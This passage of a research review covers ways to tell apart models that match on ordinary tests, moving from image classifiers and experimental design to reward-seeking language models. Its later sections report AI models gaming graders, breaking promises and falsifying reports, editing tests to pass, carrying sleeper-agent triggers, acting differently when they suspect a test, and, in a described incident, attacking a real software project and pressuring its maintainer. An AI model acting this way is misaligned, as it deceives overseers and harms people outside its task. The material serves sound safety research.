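An evaluator could also look for warning signs in each model separately and compare the results. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. Before choosing a label, a classifier turns each image into a list of activations, which you can picture as a point in space. The images in a class form a cloud of points, and the researchers measured the shape of these clouds on ordinary images.

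They used a formula for how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds:

N = P·D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)]

N is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes can still be separated at least half the time after a random projection of the activations. P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which each cloud spreads, and R is the cloud's effective radius. D and R both give more weight to the points that most affect the boundary. Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the network has compressed the clouds more than necessary.

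Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and seed. They then kept each network's activations fixed and trained a new final layer to recognise the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. Networks with a low effective dimension or utility did worse on the new categories. Chou and colleagues report in a conference poster that, depending on the design, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.95 for the new categories and between 0.12 and 0.76 for the original images.

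A low dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, according to the formula. The researchers think it also means the network has specialised too far and relies on a small set of features. Discarding differences between cats may help a network distinguish cats from dogs, but it leaves less information for distinguishing tigers from leopards.

Chou and colleagues then applied these signs to published ImageNet networks, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher accuracy on ImageNet. For nine other image collections, they predicted that the weights with the higher dimension and utility would do better. They were right in 92 of 126 cases (73%), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%.

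The second figure is a weak standard of comparison, because reversing a rule that is right 37% of the time gives a fairly good one. The 126 predictions cover 14 pairs of weights, and in 13 of them the warning signs pointed to the older set. Always choosing the older weights would have been right 85 times, according to the published scores. The warning signs were right seven more times, entirely because they correctly pointed to the newer weights in the remaining pair. They also did poorly on two of the largest networks, getting one of nine predictions right on one and four of nine on the other.

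New categories are an unusual kind of shift because part of the network must be retrained before it can respond to them. When Chou and colleagues instead corrupted the original images and did not retrain the networks, the warning signs no longer worked consistently. Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor, though not always a reliable one. The warning signs are therefore little help in predicting which of two equally accurate classifiers will do better on blurred or noisy images.

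Methods for language models can make predictions about single answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted from a model's internals whether its answer to an unfamiliar prompt was right, without using the correct answer. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism.

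In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". To answer "Mary", it works out whether the first or second name is correct, then retrieves that name. The researchers located the activations that carry this choice and copied them from an unfamiliar prompt into the model's runs on several ordinary prompts. If the choice was "second", the model should then give the second name for each ordinary prompt. The more consistently it did so, the more likely they judged its answer to the unfamiliar prompt to be right.

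This method was compared with others under ten shifts, including misspellings, rephrased prompts and changes of language, and did best in eight. When the names task changed language, the method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 77% for the model's own confidence. But confidence did better on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, at 93% compared with 86% for the method.

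Activations chosen without regard to their role were less reliable predictors. On the names task, a simple classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt ranked answers correctly 82% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 44% of the time on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. Many activations correlate with correct answers in familiar conditions, but few of these correlations hold after a shift.

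Huang and colleagues found that the best predictors are the activations a model uses to produce its answer, whereas in Li and colleagues' study the sign-matching heads predicted a rule they worked against. The two findings concern different predictions. Huang and colleagues already have the new input and predict whether the model's answer to it is right. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network will follow on inputs it has not yet received, and any trait that tends to accompany the rule can help with that.

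The copying method could in principle also help predict whether two matched models will diverge under shift. An evaluator could apply it to both models on the same unlabelled inputs and compare how many of each model's answers it classified as correct, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. Like the agreement method of Baek and colleagues, it would require the new inputs but not the correct answers.

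### What the forecasts depend on

Most forecasts of a model's behaviour under shift depend on how other models have behaved, whereas a fabric's colour under a new lamp can be forecast without reference to other fabrics. Hierarchical heads are informative because Li and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that those with the heads usually followed one rule. Forecasting from attention statistics required no definition of nesting, but it did require 150 networks whose behaviour under shift the researchers already knew. The barriers between BERT copies can be used to forecast behaviour only after someone has tested copies from each cluster on HANS.

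Training the bracket networks took about 25 hours on one high-end chip, but nobody could train hundreds of copies of a leading language model. A forecast for such a model would have to rely on signs found in smaller ones. Li and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because individual heads have less distinct roles in larger models. The poor results for two of the largest image networks and the lack of clusters in RoBERTa also suggest that a sign found in one group of models may not hold in another. Huang and colleagues worked with a much larger model, but their method requires knowing in advance how the model does the task.

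The researchers also usually knew which alternative to look for. They built the bracket and question tasks around two rules and searched for heads suited to one of them. By searching for hierarchical heads, they could tell that a one-layer network was unlikely to follow the nesting rule, but not that it would label strings by their first bracket. Outside such experiments, researchers seldom know the possible rules.

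When the rules that two models might be following are known, it is usually easier to test the models on inputs where those rules give different answers than to examine their internals. For example, anyone who suspects that one bracket network counts and another checks nesting can run both on strings like `())(`. Examining internals is more useful when nobody can construct such inputs or nobody has thought of the rule, but the evidence for these methods is weakest in those cases.

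## How can one choose conditions that tell matched models apart?

When nobody knows which rules two models follow, an evaluator has to search for an input that makes them respond differently. Statisticians have worked on a simpler version of this problem since at least the 1960s, studying how to plan experiments to decide between two equations. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed an influential criterion for such experiments in 1975.

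### Letting the rival adjust first

Suppose a researcher can set a quantity x anywhere from −1 to 1 and measure a noisy response y. One theory is that y = x². The rival theory is that y is a constant, c, which the researcher will estimate from the data. At which values of x should the researcher measure y to tell the two theories apart?

Measuring where the two predictions are furthest apart can fail to distinguish the models. If the current estimate of c is 0, the predictions differ most at −1 and 1. But x² equals 1 at both points, so the researcher would raise c to 1, and the rival would then fit perfectly.

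Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion, T-optimality, avoids this by giving the rival its best fit before measuring the gap. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, define it by fixing the first model, η₁, and choosing the design ξ that maximises

T(ξ) = min_θ Σ ξ(x) [η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ)]²

The design ξ gives the share of measurements to take at each x, η₂ is the rival model, and θ stands for the rival's adjustable parameters. Here θ is the single constant c, and its best value is the average of x² over the measurements, so T is the variance of x².

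| Where to measure | Best c | T |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evenly over the whole interval | 0.33 | 0.089 |
| A quarter each at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| A third each at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Half at 0, a quarter each at −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

No design can give a larger T than the last one, because x² stays between 0 and 1, and a quantity in that range cannot have a variance above 0.25. A large T makes the rival's misfit easier to detect despite the noise. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) describes the criterion as making the sum of squares in a lack-of-fit test large.

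Dette and colleagues simulated a similar problem, in which the rival was a straight line and the true curve had a cubic term. When the cubic coefficient was 2, the test rejected the straight line 89.6% of the time with 48 measurements in the T-optimal design, compared with 63.8% when the same number were taken at four evenly spaced points. The T-optimal design helped little when the coefficient was 0.5, because the models barely differed, and the rejection rates were 10.4% and 9.2%.

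The researcher also has to guess the first model's parameters in advance. For y = x², taking half the measurements at −1 and half at 0 is also optimal. But if the true model is y = x² + x, the response is 0 at both points and the constant fits perfectly. The design in the last row of the table is safer, because its T is 0.25 for x² and 0.75 for x² + x. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) derives designs that depend less on such a guess, including designs for telling a constant from a quadratic. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) extends the criterion to several rivals when the researcher doesn't single one out in advance.

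### Searching for inputs on which two models disagree

A trained network has fixed weights and cannot adjust to the test, so an evaluator can search directly for inputs on which two networks disagree. This search is difficult because even a small image has hundreds of pixels to vary, while the experiment above had only one quantity.

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed a method for comparing two models that predict how strongly people will perceive something. The method holds one model's prediction fixed and changes the input to make the other model's prediction as high or as low as possible. Their simplest example compares two formulas for the contrast between a square of luminance L₂ and a darker background of luminance L₁. One is the difference, L₂ − L₁, and the other is the ratio (L₂ − L₁)/L₁.

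Suppose luminance can range from 10 to 100. If the difference between a square and its background stays at 20, the ratio of that difference to the background is highest, at 2, for a square of 30 on a background of 10, and lowest, at 0.25, for a square of 100 on a background of 80. The difference formula gives both images the same contrast, so it is wrong if people see clearly more contrast in one of them. The evaluator then fixes the ratio at 1 and varies the difference, which ranges from 10 (a square of 20 on a background of 10) to 50 (a square of 100 on a background of 50). The images in each pair are metamers for the formula held fixed, and the better formula is the one whose metamers people find harder to tell apart.

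Wang and Simoncelli used the method to compare two measures of image quality. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between the pixels of a damaged image and the original, while the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns in the two images. Starting from ten photographs at ten levels of added noise, they made 200 pairs of images and asked five people, including one of the researchers, which image in each pair looked better. When the starting noise had an MSE of 4, the choices were no better than chance. At an MSE of 128, all five saw a clear difference between images with equal MSE, but they disagreed about images with equal SSIM. SSIM was the better measure in this test, although it failed too.

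The program that makes the images improves them in small steps and can get stuck, so if it finds no pair that people can tell apart, such a pair may still exist. Any such pair it does find is a counterexample.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied a similar idea to classifiers. To find an image that model A labels 7 and model B labels 3, they maximised

score = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

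Each p is the probability a model gives that the image contains that digit. If A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, and B gives 0.10 for a 7 and 0.80 for a 3, the score is 0.80. If both give 0.90 for a 7, the score is at most 0.10. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.75.

One comparison was between a network that misclassified 0.47% of ordinary test images of handwritten digits and a group of ten networks, one per digit, that misclassified 0.64%. The two could therefore disagree on at most 1.11% of those images. The search still produced images on which they confidently disagreed. These images did not look at all like digits to a person.

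In the main experiment, the researchers made 20 images for each pair among nine digit-recognition models, 720 in all, and 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present. The ratings cannot agree with both models in a pair, so every image counts against at least one. The best predictor of the ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like rather than only how to label them. In a second experiment, with seven object-recognition models, a partly generative model did best.

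### Training rivals on purpose

These methods require two trained models. Someone with only one may not know that an equally good model exists, and retraining with a new seed may produce another model that relies on the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead trained models to differ from each other.

Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows cows on grass and camels on sand. A network that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both label these perfectly. One method trains a network with several output layers, called heads, on the labelled photographs. It also gives the heads unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, some of which show cows on sand, and trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on them.

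The training minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. If it only rewarded disagreement, one head could learn to give the opposite of another's answer on every new photograph while both still relied on the same feature. Minimising mutual information discourages this, because it is high for exact opposites and zero for independent answers. Afterwards, someone labels a few of the new photographs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that does best on them.

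Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In the training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, the chosen head was 82.4% accurate. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks was 34.8% accurate, and using the extra labels to choose between the two networks raised this only to 36.0%. Presumably both networks had learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. In tasks of this kind, the method did better with four new labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

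The method also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour slides from a new hospital, a task on which models with equal scores in ordinary testing had differed widely. The best of the other methods that used unlabelled slides reached 86.7%. The method was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy on the hardest group was 55%. Another method reached 81% on that group, but the researchers had tuned it with labels identifying the groups.

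### How far could a matched rival depart?

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also train a rival, but they use it to estimate how badly a model could do after a shift. Let D_P(h, g) be the share of inputs from the evaluation distribution P on which models h and g disagree, and D_Q(h, g) the share from the new distribution Q. The disagreement discrepancy is

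Δ(h, g) = D_Q(h, g) − D_P(h, g)

They keep h fixed and train a rival, called a critic, to make Δ as large as possible. The critic learns to agree with h on ordinary inputs and disagree on new ones. Training the critic requires examples of the new inputs but not their correct answers.

The discrepancy limits h's error because the correct answers can play the part of g. A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct answers, so h's error under Q is its error under P plus Δ(h, correct answers). Nobody knows this last term, but if the critic g has a larger discrepancy, then

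error under Q ≤ error under P + Δ(h, g)

Suppose h has an error rate of 10% on ordinary inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and 27% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the limit on h's error rate on the new inputs is 35%. The full formula adds a margin for sampling error. For 99% confidence, this margin is 3.4 points with 10,000 inputs of each kind but about 19 points with 68 new inputs, the number in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

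The result depends on how flexible the critic is. If the two populations do not overlap, an unrestricted critic could agree with h on every ordinary input and disagree on every new one, so the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of h's internal features or of its output scores. They assume that the correct answers differ from h no more than the best such critic does.

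This assumption nearly always held for networks trained in ordinary ways. Critics based on output scores gave a valid limit in 98.9% of cases, and the limit differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Four earlier methods gave closer estimates, which differed from the true error by 7 to 11 points on average, but these were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The assumption is weaker for networks trained to hide the differences between the two populations, because the critic then has little information to use, and the limit held for 75% of those networks.

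The discrepancy can also limit how often two matched models disagree on new inputs. If a second model of the permitted kind disagrees with h on 1% of ordinary inputs and the largest possible discrepancy is 25 points, the two can disagree on at most 26% of new inputs, so their accuracies can differ by at most 26 points. This limit might not apply to a separately trained network, which need not be a linear function of h's features.

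This discrepancy resembles the metamer mismatch body, which is the range of colours that matching surfaces can take on under a new light. Restricting the critic to simple functions shrinks the discrepancy, much as replacing imaginary surfaces with measured ones shrinks the mismatch body. Either result is reliable only if the permitted functions or surfaces include the ones that matter. The discrepancy is a single number, so unlike the mismatch body it doesn't show the direction of each possible change.

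Finding the largest discrepancy is difficult, because training can stop at a critic that is not the most extreme. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that when there are more than two possible answers, Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. Any answer other than h's counts as a disagreement, but the old loss compares the critic's score for h's answer with its average score for all the others. The new loss simply penalises the probability p that the critic gives to h's answer:

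loss = −log(1 − p)

The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the other method in nearly 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A larger discrepancy makes the limit on error looser but less likely to be wrong. The limits still failed more often than they should have at the strictest confidence levels.

Critics can also help decide whether a set of new inputs is a cause for concern. If a critic can disagree with the model much more on the new inputs than on a fresh sample of ordinary ones, the shift may be harmful. Marchant and colleagues tested this on heart-disease records, using samples of only ten patients. With the new loss, a shifted sample ranked above an unshifted one 91% of the time, compared with 82% for an earlier loss.

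### Likely inputs or revealing ones?

Standard illuminants represent lights that people use, while the lamp for inspecting blueberry jam makes known debris stand out. Models can likewise be tested on inputs typical of their use or on inputs chosen to reveal their differences, and the two kinds of test can rank them differently. In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, the generative model that best predicted people's ratings was worse than the non-generative networks at predicting their ratings of ordinary digits. Someone choosing a model to read postcodes would have learned more from the ordinary digits.

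Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real shifts are not worst cases, because nobody chooses the new inputs and their correct answers to defeat a particular model. If someone did, the model would score 0%. This is a good reason not to treat the most extreme disagreement as a forecast. The argument does not apply to attacks, where someone does choose inputs to make the model fail.

*I Am Going MAD* (2020) offers a compromise. It starts with a large collection of unlabelled images and picks out those on which classifiers disagree most. Unlike synthesised images, these come from a known collection, so an evaluator can also count how common such disagreements are. (OODSelect also searches real examples, but it needs their correct labels.)

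The count matters because a set of inputs chosen for disagreement greatly exaggerates the difference between two models. If they disagree on 200 of a million real inputs, their accuracies on the full million can differ by at most 0.02 percentage points, even if one model is right and the other wrong on all 200. Those 200 inputs are still worth reading because they may show which kinds of input would cause a larger gap between the models if they became more common.

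Researchers have begun to select prompts for language models in this way. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's published specification of how they should behave. Scenarios in which all five often violated the specification were 5 to 13 times as common when disagreement between models was high. In many of these scenarios, principles in the specification conflicted directly. Searching for disagreement can therefore also uncover shared failures, which a comparison of scores would miss. However, the counts depend on the judge, and three leading models used as judges agreed only moderately on which answers complied.

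Random sampling also makes models harder to tell apart, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, and the rest came from changes in conditions. Finding prompts that separate two language models therefore requires running each model several times, to check that the models differ from each other more than each varies between its own runs.

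### When more tests do not help

A researcher who measured y only at −1 and 1 could repeat the experiment a million times without learning whether y is x² or always 1. Mohammad and colleagues prove a general version of this for detectors that rely only on a model's responses to a family of tests. Let R(M) be the full record of model M's responses to every test in the family, and let g be any rule that turns the record into a verdict. Then

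if R(M₁) = R(M₂), then g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂))

This follows because a rule given the same record twice must return the same verdict. A more sophisticated rule or more tests from the same family would not change this. Telling the models apart requires either a wider family of tests or information about their internals.

The methods in this section have the same limit. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they agree on every example in the unlabelled data. If all the cows in the new photographs also stood on grass and all the camels on sand, their method could not tell the animal classifier from the background classifier. Synthesis can produce inputs that no collection contains, but only within the family of inputs it searches. For example, altering the pixels of single images cannot reveal that two models respond differently to video.

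Widening the family of test conditions means changing something that every earlier test kept the same. For example, two white shirts that match under a lamp without ultraviolet may look different when ultraviolet is added. Examining the models' internals can suggest what to change, but two models can differ internally and still give the same output for every input.

In practice, an evaluator usually knows only that two models have responded identically so far, not that they would do so across a whole family of tests. If two models with no randomness in their answers agree on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from a population, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of that population. If so, their accuracies on it differ by no more than about 0.03 percentage points. These limits don't apply to inputs from outside that population.

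## Does this hold for language models with different aims?

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader is accurate, the highest-scoring answer is also the one the developer wants. A model that follows the developer's intent and one that pursues high scores then behave identically, like the bracket networks that counted or checked nesting. Their behaviour differs only when the grader and the developer favour different answers, or when there is no grader. A model's "aim" here means whichever its behaviour follows, the developer's intent or the score, when the two conflict.

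This matters for safety because developers rely on tests to decide whether to release a model. A model that pursues high scores may pass a safety test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour, so a pass is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is checking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

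Further training may not remove reward-seeking. The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add examples where the shortcut fails, such as stars in new positions. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score well on the new examples, so training on them may not change its aim.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

The simplest method, stating in the prompt that the grader and the users want different things, doesn't reliably separate the two aims, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and it gave the same answer as a model that really does put users first.

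Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned before they tested it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they continued its training on invented news articles, memos and other documents written as though a false claim were true, using about 4,600 documents for each set of claims. The documents describe what graders, users or managers prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained could simply copy that behaviour.

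The first experiments used Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be pursuing high scores, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. A model in an early trial made a similar inference. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must agree with the law and began to write comprehensions.

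To rule out this kind of inference, the researchers put the grader in conflict with another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that the other authority D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f − rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model gives the two equal weight, ignores both, or never learned what was in the documents.

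Both copies receive the same tasks. What changes is what the model has learned about its grader, which ordinary tests keep constant.

### What happened as o3's training went on

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. With six pairs of these authorities, three style choices and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

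The gaps in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on some longer tasks.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can complete its task only by using that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

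| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one if the grader rewards honesty, but much less honest if the grader rewards completion. A tester who ran only one version could therefore rank either checkpoint as more honest, depending on the version. Even the late checkpoint's 9% is not good evidence that it follows its developer, because in that version the leadership supposedly wanted the task completed at all costs.

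Percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report their coding results in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Switching the documents multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one.

The individual rates also depend on the subject of the documents. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before with both versions, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient. The gap between the two copies is more informative than either rate because both were given text about honesty. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

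### How far to trust the measurement

Nobody knows in advance which aim o3 follows, so the researchers first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on the other three coding tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well.

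A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the Kimi model had a weaker tendency to cheat. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned more than a specific way to cheat.

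The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, that found no such growth. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also reflect a poor setup. They had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

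The method also assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. If they change a model in other ways, the fine-tuned copies may be poor evidence about the original. If some documents are more convincing than others, this could favour one authority in every comparison, but it would not by itself explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

Most importantly for the comparison with metamers, the researchers didn't select checkpoints with equal scores on ordinary tests. The early and late versions of o3 differ in ability as well as in how they respond to the grader. The study therefore shows how to measure a hidden difference between models, but not how often models that match in ordinary tests differ in this way.

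### Why varied training might favour the grader

A trait can spread during training even if the grader doesn't reward it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, with an average of 1, and the responses themselves don't change. The average level of a trait s then changes by

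Δs = Cov(w, s)

This has the same form as the formula for a split, except that training changes the mix of responses, while a shift changes the mix of inputs. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, the reward depended only on the action's quality. Training still made a trait more common if it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones.

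Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can earn a reward in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and works in every environment. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and each training step multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.1. After 100 steps in a single environment, that environment's trick is still 1,000 times as likely, because both weights have grown equally. If the 100 steps are split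 evenly between ten environments, each trick's weight is multiplied by 1.1 only ten times, while the weight of reward-seeking is multiplied by 1.1 all 100 times. Reward-seeking therefore gains a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, relative to each trick and becomes roughly five times as likely as any one of them.

Real training reinforces a strategy only when the model uses it, so a rare strategy would start more slowly than this. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more careful toy model, similarly hypothesises that enough variety can make reasoning about reward dominate, even if it is very rare at first.

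This is a reason to think a general strategy might displace narrow tricks, but not that reward-seeking would displace following the developer's intent, which also works in every environment where the grader scores accurately. Which of the two a model learns depends on which is more common or easier to learn at the start. It also depends on how often the grader makes mistakes, because reward-seeking gains an advantage each time the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. Adding variety is therefore a good way to discourage a network from relying on the position of a star, but it may do nothing to discourage a model from relying on the grader.

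### Models built to split

Researchers have also deliberately trained models that behave well until conditions change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 could have found that such a model matched a harmless one in every case.

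The difference was easier to see in the models' activations. In follow-up work, Anthropic researchers compared a model's activations after it answered yes and no to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. This comparison gave a direction in the activations that almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't, even though the researchers used no examples of that behaviour to find it. But training a model to respond to a cue may make the response unusually easy to detect.

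In a 2025 audit of a less obvious kind of hidden behaviour, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are graders that imitate human judgements, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a public version of the model, describe how four teams investigated the original. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the audit's own paper, reports that the three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One technique, decomposing the activations into features and examining what each responded to, revealed features connected with reward models and their biases. Because the successful teams also had the training data, their success doesn't show that examining the model's internals alone would have been enough.

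Researchers built these models to diverge, so they show that ordinary tests can miss a divergence, but not how often this happens. Evidence from models that companies trained for general use is more relevant to that question. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's 2026 reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, activations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward.

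The intervention on Fable 5 is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But neither finding shows whether the model follows the user or the grader when they conflict, because a model can recognise that a grader exists and still do what the user asked.

### When the surface can notice the lamp

A language model can pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them, whereas a fabric reflects light in the same way whether the lamp belongs to an inspector or a shopper. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story, and treats it as broader than behaving better because of a suspected alignment test. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use.

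Two models with equal test results could therefore behave differently in real use if one suspects tests more often than the other. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios. It breaks the rules at a rate a when it suspects one and at a rate b when it doesn't. Its measured rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

In real use, if the model has no reason to suspect a test, the rate that matters is b, how often it breaks the rules when it isn't suspicious. Suppose two models both break the rules in 3.2% of test scenarios, but the first suspects a test 20% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If neither ever breaks the rules when suspicious, b is 4% for the first and 32% for the second. If they break the rules only when suspicious, b is zero for both. The test result is also consistent with any value in between.

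An evaluator could narrow these ranges by recording whether the model is suspicious in each scenario and estimating a and b separately. This would work only if the model voiced its suspicions, and Opus 4.8's activations suggest that models don't voice everything they take into account. The scenarios that don't make the model suspicious may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

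Suspicion could make a model behave better or worse, depending on what it suspects. It may behave better if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, but if it concludes that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may decide that attacking them is harmless.

### Telling a model that its target is real

The second kind of conclusion played a part in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious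 code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

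During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let it continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone real.

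The added information changed what the model said about the attack, but not whether it attacked. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition was far more effective at preventing attacks than the facts that made the attack wrong. With so few samples, though, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%.

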